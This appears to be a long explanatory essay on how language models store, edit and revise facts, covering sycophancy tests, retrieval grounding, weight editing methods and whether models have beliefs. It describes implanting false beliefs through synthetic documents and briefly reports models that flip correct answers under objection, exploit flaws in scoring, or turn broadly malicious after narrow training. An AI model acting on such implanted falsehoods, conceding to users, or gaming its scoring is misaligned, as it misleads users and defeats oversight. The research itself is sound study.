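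UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told reporters that models have an incentive to agree with their users. This may be right, but the test doesn't show whether models change their answers to agree with the user or because they treat any objection as a sign of error. Treating objections this way is useful when the first answer is wrong. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. A model that reversed every true-or-false answer on request would also correct all its errors, but it would abandon every correct answer too. To measure judgment, a tester has to raise the same objection to right and wrong answers and compare how often the model changes each.

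### Grounding in documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The passages can supply facts too recent or too rare for the model to have learned in training. They also make an answer easier to check, because a reader can compare it with the retrieved text.

Retrieval doesn't guarantee that a passage is relevant or true, or that the model will use it. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six models in which adding a passage made them disregard answers they otherwise knew in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. The amount of text also matters. In a 2022 study that *Three Regimes* also cites, models given 50 to 100 passages gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time.

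A tester can score how well a document supports an answer by splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one. If a passage states only that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk in 1991, and the answer repeats this but adds that forty people came, the passage supports two of the three claims, the place and the year. An answer that makes no claims has no unsupported ones, so Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark first rejects answers that don't address the request, then judges whether the document supports the remaining answers.

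Language models usually do this judging, and their mistakes affect the scores. In the climate study, the strongest models were only 71–77% accurate at deciding whether evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Checking a reply against a short document may be easier. If a judge were right 75% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims, a system with support for all its claims would score 75%, and one with support for 60% of its claims would score 55%. The real difference of 40 points would look like 20.

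An answer supported by a document may still have come from memory, since an ordinary document often agrees with what the model has stored. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) reports a case in which familiar content seems to have kept a model from reading at all. GPT-4o-mini had to find the entry for a given key in a store of pages. It could open an index of sections, then an index of the pages in a section, then a page. Each trial ended if the model used 100,000 tokens. The table shows how often it submitted the right entry.

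| Entries in the store | Random strings | Numbers | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 200 | 95% | 100% | 27% |
| 500 | 90% | 100% | 43% |

With 200 encyclopedia entries, 22 of the 30 trials ran out of tokens, and in most trials the model never opened a page. Mainen concludes that the model recognised the subjects and generated plausible entries from parametric memory. It could not do this with random strings, so it followed the index.

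Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. With a single index of pages, the same model found the right encyclopedia entry every time in a store of 200 and 90% of the time in a store of 500. In the two-level version, each section held 100 entries, and the collapse began at the first store size with more than one section. Choosing a section for an encyclopedia entry meant comparing words alphabetically, while the other two kinds of content used numbers as keys. Testing the model on invented entries under invented words would remove the familiarity but keep the alphabetical order.

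Mainen also tested the much stronger GPT-5.4, but only on random strings, where it made no mistakes, so we don't know whether newer models skip familiar documents. Mainen's proposed remedy, which doesn't depend on the answer, is to have a conventional program follow the index and put the right page into the prompt, so the model can't skip opening it.

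## Changing one fact and what ought to follow

A passage in the prompt affects a model's answers only while it stays there. A lasting correction, which researchers call knowledge editing, has to change the weights or store the new fact where the system will find it again. Knowledge editing is also a sharper test of connected knowledge than comparing answers to related questions, because if a model works out several answers from one stored fact, changing that fact should change all of them. Xu and colleagues did not test this with their neighbouring questions, and they left out facts that change over time.

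Suppose a model has learned that a nurse called Anna lives in Paris, and a developer changes the city to Rome.

| Question | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city does Anna live in? | Paris | Rome | The edit itself |
| Which country does she live in? | France | Italy | Rome is in Italy |
| What is the official language there? | French | Italian | It follows from the country |
| Which time zone is she in? | Central European | Central European | Paris and Rome share it |
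| Where was she born? | Lyon | Lyon | Moving doesn't change a birthplace |
| Which language does she use at work? | French | Probably Italian | Some employers in Rome use French |
| Where does her husband live? | Paris | Unclear | He may have stayed behind |

A model that failed to apply the edit would still get the time zone right, so that question would be informative only if Anna had moved somewhere like Lisbon, where clocks run an hour behind. Here, the country and the official language show whether the edit has spread. A model that recalls Anna's city and then that city's country will now answer Italy. But if the model also stored "Anna lives in France" as a separate fact, it may still answer France, placing her in Rome and in France at once.

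### A new value for an old key

The best-known direct method, ROME, comes from the same 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues as causal tracing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, describe it as a small change to a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. It treats that layer as an associative memory, with the subject as the key and the new answer as the value. In outline, it has three steps:

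1. Run text about Anna through the model and save the vector that reaches the layer's memory matrix at the last token of her name. This is the key **k**.
2. Search for a value **v**ₙₑₓₜ that makes the model complete "Anna lives in" with "Rome".
3. Change the matrix **S** so that the key returns this value instead of the old one, **v**.

If the key has length 1, the simplest change that does this is:

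new **S** = **S** + (**v**ₙₑₓₜ − **v**)**k**ᵀ

The edit also changes what is returned for any other key that overlaps with Anna's. If the overlap is 0.3, the result shifts by 30% of the difference between Anna's new and old values, so the edit may disturb facts about similar people. ROME's actual formula includes a correction that reduces this effect, and the later method AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that the keys of other facts hardly use. MEMIT extends direct editing to thousands of facts, while MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

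Nothing in the formula refers to France or Italy. It changes what Anna's key returns in one layer but does not change any separate entry for her country. It can also change too much. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), methods of this kind are especially prone to overfitting to the subject, which here could mean also giving Rome as Anna's birthplace.

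The key may not represent the subject cleanly either. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that the vector at the end of a name also reflects the words before it. Their edits worked best when the sentence was short, but short sentences left out the context that links one fact to another. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment.

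### Testing the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether an edit also updates the facts that depend on it and leaves other facts unchanged. Some questions use another name for the subject, and others require a second fact, such as which country the new city is in. The editing methods often failed to update the dependent facts. A simple method that states the new fact in the prompt performed best.

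In the same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, which asks questions that need two to four steps. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that edited models did worse on questions with more steps. Some decline is inevitable, since each extra step can introduce an error.

RippleEdits can also make comparisons between methods misleading, because it scores an edit's consequences only if the edit itself succeeded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that each method is therefore scored on a different set of questions. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could appear to be good at updating related facts.

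Models that reason before answering are a harder case because they may recall old facts while reasoning. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "single" columns, each edit starts from the original model, and in the "sequence" columns, the edits accumulate.

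| Method | Edited question, single | Reworded question, single | Consequences, single | Edited question, sequence | Consequences, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 | 42 | 18.0 | 1 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 42 | 15.5 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 24 | 8.9 | 46 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 85 | 84 | 41.9 | 90 | 45.3 |

SCR doesn't change the model's weights, but stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. It did far better than the direct edits, but its score for consequences was still only about half its score for the edited question. ROME had the same ratio for single edits, so much of SCR's advantage on consequences may come from more edits succeeding rather than from the model drawing conclusions more reliably from the successful ones. Damage to the weights can't explain SCR's failures. The model may have lacked the other facts it needed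 or failed to combine them, or the search may have missed the new fact when the question didn't mention it directly.

In individual cases, Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact in its reasoning. Some models invented explanations that reconciled the new fact with the old one. After a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit's average score, which also counts unrelated questions, was 24 on this model and 35 on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model of the same size. A comparison of two small models isn't enough to show that thinking caused the difference.

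In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in thinking models that also read images. Editing studies often measure success by feeding the model the intended answer and checking how well it predicts each word, so the model never writes its own reasoning. By this measure, edits to Vision-R1 looked nearly perfect. When the model wrote freely, its reasoning sometimes led it to reject the edit. Shown a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university, UNAM, and told that it was Brasenose College, Oxford, the model recognised the library and rejected the claim. Huang and colleagues count this as a failed edit, though one would also want a reliable model to refuse to misidentify a famous building.

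Edits can damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. After 100 edits with ROME, the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' thinking model on mathematics fell almost to zero, while AlphaEdit did little harm. But in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit reduced a Qwen model's score on MMLU exam questions to 27.5%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy also fell to chance for two other combinations of model and editing method. The models kept answering questions about the edited facts correctly.

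Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Hidden states vary much less in some directions than in others, so a shift of 0.01 is trivial where values usually vary by 1 but is ten times the normal variation where they vary by 0.001. In their tests, larger relative shifts came with worse scores for ROME and mostly for MEMIT, but not for AlphaEdit. The calculation doesn't show that the model uses the directions with little variation.

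### Facts taught through documents

Slocum and colleagues compared direct editing with two other ways of giving a model a false fact. One was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote. The other was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, that treat the fact as true. Most tests used Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

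They judged how deeply the model had absorbed a fact in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it, for example when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps to the fact when told to distrust its training, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether probes place the fact among true statements or false ones.

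| Method | Generality | Robustness | Ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Mostly good | Poor | Mostly read as true |
| Direct edit (AlphaEdit) | Poor | Poor | Mostly not read as true |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly good | Mostly good | Mostly read as true |

A truth probe is not enough, because it classified the prompted facts as true even though the prompted model often abandoned them when challenged. Training a model to treat facts in its prompt like facts from documents helps, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that the model still abandoned these facts under repeated objections more easily than facts taught through the documents themselves.

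Beliefs about basic science and history were the hardest to change. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. False claims were easier to implant when the original model gave them a higher probability, and it already tended to believe some of the easiest ones. For example, the researchers taught it that surprising real events from after its original training, such as the fall of the Assad government, hadn't happened.

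A stricter probe could separate most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It failed on all the false events from after the model's training and on three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues caution that the model may still believe falsehoods that the probe can distinguish. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that.

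Facts from documents also withstood reasoning better than Ren and colleagues' direct edits did. The researchers implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, told it to look for contradictions and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. More reasoning made almost no difference. The model rarely changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning, whether the answer was true or false.

The variety of the documents mattered as much as their number. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well, but it used the fact much less in related tasks. Varied documents might help a model connect the fact with what it already knows. A simpler possibility is that the model read some of the fact's implications instead of inferring them, such as that bakeries replace their ovens more often. The researchers wrote the documents from a long description of a world in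 which the fact was true, and that description included some of its implications.

Later work has had mixed results with the method. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked but often didn't act on it in other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that implanted beliefs did not stop models from misbehaving more widely after learning to exploit flaws in how their work was scored.

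### Which beliefs to give up

Testing the consequences of changing a fact requires knowing what they should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Philosophers have studied the same difficulty for decades as belief revision.

Suppose the model believes that Anna's husband lives in Paris and that the couple live in the same city. It now learns that Anna lives in Rome. The three statements can't all be true, so the model has to give up at least one of its old beliefs. It could conclude that the husband has moved as well, or that the couple live apart, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Under the classical theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, the model should give up whatever explains and informs least. Philosophers have proposed many ways of deciding what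 that is, but none is generally accepted.

Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, so there is no basis for an answer key that accepts only one of these. With more drastic edits, it is even harder to determine what should follow. If the moon is made of cheese, either the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese or someone lied about what they brought back.

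An edit usually consists only of a prompt and a new answer, with no source or explanation, which makes it harder to tell what else should change. An edit that changes Anna's home from Paris to Rome could reflect a move or correct a mistake. If she has just moved, Paris is still the right answer to where she lived last year, but if the old entry was wrong, that answer should change too.

Probability theory can handle consequences that are likely but not certain. Suppose that nurses use Italian at work 90% of the time in Rome and 1% of the time in Paris, and that the edit should leave the model 95% sure of Rome and 5% sure of Paris. The probability that Anna uses Italian at work is then:

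0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.86

With the two cities swapped, as they were before the edit, it was 0.05. A good edit should therefore move this answer most of the way to Italian without making it certain.

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which they could calculate such probabilities exactly. They generated 204 million tokens of text about 100,000 facts, with dependencies such as a person's education affecting their likely occupation, and trained a model with 83 million weights on it. When they edited where someone had studied, the model gave the new answer every time. In cases where the edit should also have changed the person's most likely occupation, the model's accuracy on occupation fell from 97% to 1% because it kept giving the old answer.

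The edit clearly failed to change the facts that should follow from it, but the model was tiny and had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. The researchers also used only one editing method, a minimal form of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how a large model would respond to better training.

This suggests scoring an edit's consequences in different ways. The question about Anna's country has one right answer. The question about her working language calls for a probability, which a tester can score by its distance from the calculated one. For the question about her husband, the tester should accept any answer consistent with the model's other answers. The tester also needs to know how the model answered before the edit. If it had placed Rome in Spain, giving Spain as Anna's country would be false but would show that the edit had spread. A complete test would also include questions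 about Paris, because Davidson and colleagues found that updated models may accept the old answer along with the new one.

### Reading a failed ripple

If the edited model outputs that Anna lives in Rome but still gives her country as France, it may have stored the two facts separately. The method may also have written the new fact badly, or the test may have required information the model could not be expected to have. A useful control is to put the new fact in the unedited model's prompt and ask for the country. If the answer is still France, the edit isn't the cause of the error. SCR's results suggest that this happens often, at least in a model with 8 billion weights.

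If the model answers correctly with the prompt but not after the edit, trying another editing method can help separate the remaining explanations. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) compared AlphaEdit with a newer method, GLIME, after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit scored about 0.4 on using the new facts in other contexts, while GLIME scored high throughout, which suggests that the editing method is one cause of failure. AlphaEdit scored less than 0.1 on Ren and colleagues' version of the same measure, so the scores also depend heavily on the test.

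*EngramEdit* (2026) changes facts in a lookup memory like DeepSeek's Engram. After the edits, the model could use the new facts to answer questions of up to four steps when it reasoned in writing. Edited facts are therefore not always isolated, but the model need not have stored them together, since once it has written "Rome" it can look up the country separately.

A more direct approach is to look for overlap in the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes a measure for comparing the weight changes that would teach a model each of two facts. If the changes are similar, learning one fact should also affect the other.

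Correct answers need controls too. To test whether a model connects a person's city with her country, a researcher could invent a person named Anna and train the model on varied documents that place her in Paris but never mention France, then on similar documents that place her in Rome but never mention Italy. The researcher would then ask the model for Anna's country with thinking switched off. If it answered "Italy", it could only have done so by combining the new fact with what it already knew about Rome.

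## Whether a system that contradicts itself can have beliefs

An edited model that places Anna in Rome but also in France has no single view of where she lives. One argument concludes from such failures that language models have no beliefs at all:

1. Believing something requires stable and connected dispositions. Someone who believes that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk will name the club however a friend words the question, reject other venues, and send a fan who wants to see where the band started to the right street.
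2. Language models' answers shift with the wording and the task.
3. Language models therefore have no beliefs, only outputs.

The conclusion follows only if the answers shift more than the first premise allows, and the argument gives no threshold. Some philosophers have set a demanding standard. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both treated coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Davidson argued that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together wouldn't be beliefs.

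### Conflicting beliefs in one person

Lewis nevertheless admitted that he had held beliefs that couldn't all be true. In a 1982 paper, he recalled thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this to his beliefs having been divided into fragments, with different fragments guiding him in different situations. Macaw's three answers about the sparrow have the same structure.

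Robert Stalnaker gave a similar account in *Inquiry* (1984), in which a person can be in several belief states at once, each guiding a different kind of action. The person may miss a conclusion because its premises belong to different states. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that such divisions can be useful, because if people automatically believe much of what they see, keeping their beliefs apart limits the damage a false one can do.

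If these accounts are right, the first premise is too strong. A believer's dispositions must be stable within a setting but can differ between settings.

### Subject, purpose or wording

Fragmentation supports the claim that language models have beliefs only if each fragment belongs to a recognisable setting. For example, one set of beliefs might guide Lewis when he walks down the street, and another when he catches a train. If a model's answer changes because a question starts with a lowercase letter, calling each answer a fragment explains nothing, because any set of answers could be described that way.

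Some older models did depend on details like this. Jacomy and Borra's *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (2024) asked models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people. Each request was worded in 32 ways, for example by changing "date" to "day" or removing the initial capital. Sampling was turned off or nearly off, so randomness in sampling explains little of the variation. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but its answers to two randomly chosen wordings matched only 70.5% of the time.

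Consistency was much higher for famous people, so wording seems to matter most where a model's knowledge is weak. Jacomy and Borra accept that models can know things in some situations, and that people are also inconsistent without noticing. But they emphasise that people are often aware of what they don't know, while these models usually gave a date anyway.

Stability also varies by subject. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used a probe to sort statements into those a model accepts, rejects or leaves open. They then measured how well each accepted statement *P* holds up beside the others:

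stability of *P* = share of the other accepted or open statements *x* for which "Given *x*, *P*" still scores above the threshold

The threshold is the lowest score of any statement the model accepts. If a model accepts or leaves open 200 other statements, and the Boardwalk statement's score stays above the threshold when paired with 150 of them, the statement's stability is 0.75. Across 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

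This measure captures some of the connectedness that the first premise requires. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, among statements that a model accepted about equally strongly, the less stable ones shifted more when a user repeatedly challenged them. But the differences between subjects may come partly from the test material, because word meanings are vaguer than the locations of cities. To show that a model's beliefs are fragmented by subject, a tester would also have to find that its answers fit together better within subjects than between them.

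Other splits depend on the task. In Davidson and colleagues' "multi-verse" state, a model produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one when asked to judge it. This is closer to the human case than a split caused by a capital letter, because producing an answer and judging one are different activities with different purposes.

### How much consistency is enough

If having beliefs required perfect consistency, no person would have them. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and they apply the same relaxed standard to models. By that standard, newer systems are better candidates for having beliefs than older ones. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, reports that larger models pass checks for consistent beliefs more often.

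Comparing models with people requires giving both the same test, which researchers rarely do. Novikova and colleagues begin their survey by saying that human communication is naturally consistent, but they also call for human evaluation to establish an acceptable baseline. West and colleagues tested both and found that people were usually better judges of answers, even where a model produced better ones. This suggests that producing and judging answers are more closely connected in people than in models, but it doesn't show how often people contradict themselves.

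Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, set a higher standard by looking for commitments so central that a believer keeps them even when unable to answer an argument against them. Their five candidates included the claims that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. In 20-turn conversations, they appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model trained on text can know anything, and used each concession against the model.

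All eight models tested in October 2025 gave way at some point. Their eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, held out longer when tested in February 2026. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to arguments about the limits of their knowledge.

Sokol and colleagues used a criterion that made failure likely. They ran each conversation five times and counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any run, even if it only suspended judgment. Over 20 turns and five runs, a model with an independent 1% chance of giving way on each turn of each run would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Turns in one conversation aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but a rare lapse could still look like a general weakness.

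Sokol and colleagues didn't test people, and they acknowledge that their results don't establish a difference between people and models. They add that no model, when it gave way, kept its claim while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument. But a model that kept its claim wouldn't have given way, so these cases can't show how often models respond like this. A system could also have ordinary beliefs without any core ones.

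### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth and set four standards for it, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement | Applied to the Oasis fact |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" as true and the same sentence with the Haçienda as false |
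| Coherence | It obeys logic, survives rewording and covers combined statements | It marks the negated sentence as false, and "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and Paris is in France" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | A probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about bands |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Changing the mark from true to false makes the model send the visiting fan somewhere else |

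A model can meet the accuracy standard without knowing about the Boardwalk. Herrmann and Levinstein compare testing a model for beliefs to interpreting a stranger who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. A tester should likewise start with facts that the model had every opportunity to learn, which may not include the early history of Oasis.

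The other two standards are meant to rule out substitutes for truth, such as "true and commonly believed", that can satisfy both accuracy and coherence. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but an observer couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject. A uniform model could still be fragmented, since it could store two conflicting beliefs in the same format.

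The evidence on these standards is mixed. Probes can be accurate on simple statements but often fail on negated ones. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction separating true from false can differ between positive and negated statements about cities, and regard it as weak evidence against uniformity. Dies and colleagues' more recent results are more favourable to coherence. The probabilities in their study typically needed adjustments of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, to become coherent. But they checked only rules that set limits on the probabilities, which are easier to satisfy than rules that fix exact values.

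Use is the hardest standard to test. A model could use the same true belief to inform a user or to mislead one, so one belief can lead to opposite answers. Marks and Tegmark tested use by altering a suspected truth representation, but no test covers everything a model does with what it has stored.

### Beliefs as tools of prediction

Interpretationists deny that a belief needs its own internal representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to treat it as wanting to win and believing certain things about the board. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended a version of interpretationism in 2025 in which a system has beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by attributing those beliefs and desires to it and assuming it is rational. On this view, contradictory answers count against belief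 only to the extent that they make the predictions less accurate.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision.

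They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is:

logit(probability of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which stay the same for every case. For example, if *a* is 0.69 and *b* is 1, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is one third. Because *z* is the same for every question about a case, an observer can estimate it from some of the answers and use it to predict the rest.

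For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate for question types and subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, although a second number should have helped if the models had used separate beliefs for different tasks.

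The method also shows how answers can conflict without a change of belief. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 40% and turns down a bet that would win two points if the event happens and lose one if it doesn't. The bet has an expected gain of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, so refusing looks inconsistent. But if the model reliably accepts such bets only above 60%, an observer can still predict what it will do. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for bets than for equivalent decisions worded differently, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

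These results are less informative about stored facts, because the prompts supplied the patient's details or the record of the game. The models were judging that evidence rather than recalling a fact, as in the Boardwalk example. A simple medical risk calculator could also pass much of the kidney test, because one score would determine all its answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

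Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, start from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's related view that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour. They had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other qualities. A formula based on earlier choices predicted new ones 80.4% of the time. But the quality the model named as most important matched the one that mattered most in the formula only 61% of the time. Even that figure overstates the models' accuracy, because naming any quality that favours the chosen option would often produce a match.

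Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". The models' choices are stable enough to predict but only weakly connected to the reasons the models give. In the original argument's terms, these models come closer to having stable dispositions than connected ones.

### One believer or many

Two answers show conflicting beliefs only if they come from the same believer. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein, Lederman and the philosopher David Chalmers all deny that the model itself is the believer, because its behaviour varies too much between contexts. Beckmann and Butlin favour treating the believer as the model running in a single conversation, or as a character it adopts. If each conversation is a separate believer, a model that names the Boardwalk in one conversation and the Haçienda in another resembles two people who disagree.

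Jonathan Birch has objected that little except the written transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention also links each step to information the network has already computed. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 such links.

Treating each conversation as a separate believer can't explain all the variation, though. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation was between pieces of reasoning, and the rest was among answers that followed the same reasoning. Answers from one conversation also helped predict answers in another, as one would expect if conversations share beliefs stored in the weights.

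### Answers that belong to a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. On this view, when the chatbot answers that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, the belief belongs to the helpful expert it is portraying. The model itself has no beliefs and no true voice behind the parts. It keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows that range as the conversation continues.

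This view leads to testable predictions about false answers. If a model is making up where Oasis first played, regenerating the reply should produce different clubs. If it is playing an honest character but its weights contain the wrong club, it should keep naming that club. If it is playing a liar, it may repeat the same falsehood within one conversation but say something else to a listener who already knows part of the truth.

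The role-play view easily explains contradictions between characters. It is less helpful when the same assistant names the Boardwalk under one wording and the Haçienda under another, because we would then have to suppose that a small change in wording selects a different character. Shanahan and colleagues also focus on base models and say it is unclear how later training affects their account.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models playing historical figures such as Darwin. Probes scored how true a statement appeared from the model's hidden states, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Telling a model to play a figure changed what it said but had little effect on these scores. The table shows the effect of further training on Llama 3.3 70B.

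| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| On answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| On the character's outlook and descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% |
| On narrow bad behaviour that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns different claims. Its probe score covers falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the rate of defending claims also covers other subjects.

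The first row supports the role-play view, because the character's assertions had little effect on how the model represented the facts. But something in the network still separated true statements from false ones while the character asserted falsehoods, which is a problem for the idea that there is nothing behind the roles the model plays. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that this distinction may reflect a related property rather than truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. The other rows suggest that training can make a role more than a performance, so the difference between playing a character and having its beliefs may be one of degree.

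### Reproducing text

The remaining view is that language models are tools for reproducing text and belief is the wrong concept for them. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Bender and colleagues' description of language models as stochastic parrots suggests a similar view. On this view, answers should agree where the training text agrees, and diverge where the text is sparse or worded differently.

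Jacomy and Borra found that consistency rose with fame, which fits this expectation. But a model that forms beliefs from text would also know more about famous people, so the pattern doesn't favour either view. Smolin and Wilder's results are harder to explain as mere copying, because the training text is unlikely to have included the patients in their test, yet one number predicted most of what the strongest models did with each case.

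Herrmann and Levinstein object that the argument from sequence prediction confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success rather than for true beliefs, but people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A network trained to predict text might likewise come to represent what is true, as the Othello network came to represent the board. Their argument shows that such a system could have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether any model does.

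Some sceptics deny that these systems have beliefs for a different reason, which consistency can't address. Shanahan suggests in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that simple chatbots lack the means to take full part in the human practice of establishing what is true. In his view, it becomes more legitimate to speak of belief as systems gain ways to consult the outside world. By this standard, a model that sometimes contradicts itself but can check a concert archive is better described as having a belief about the Boardwalk than a consistent one that can't check anything.
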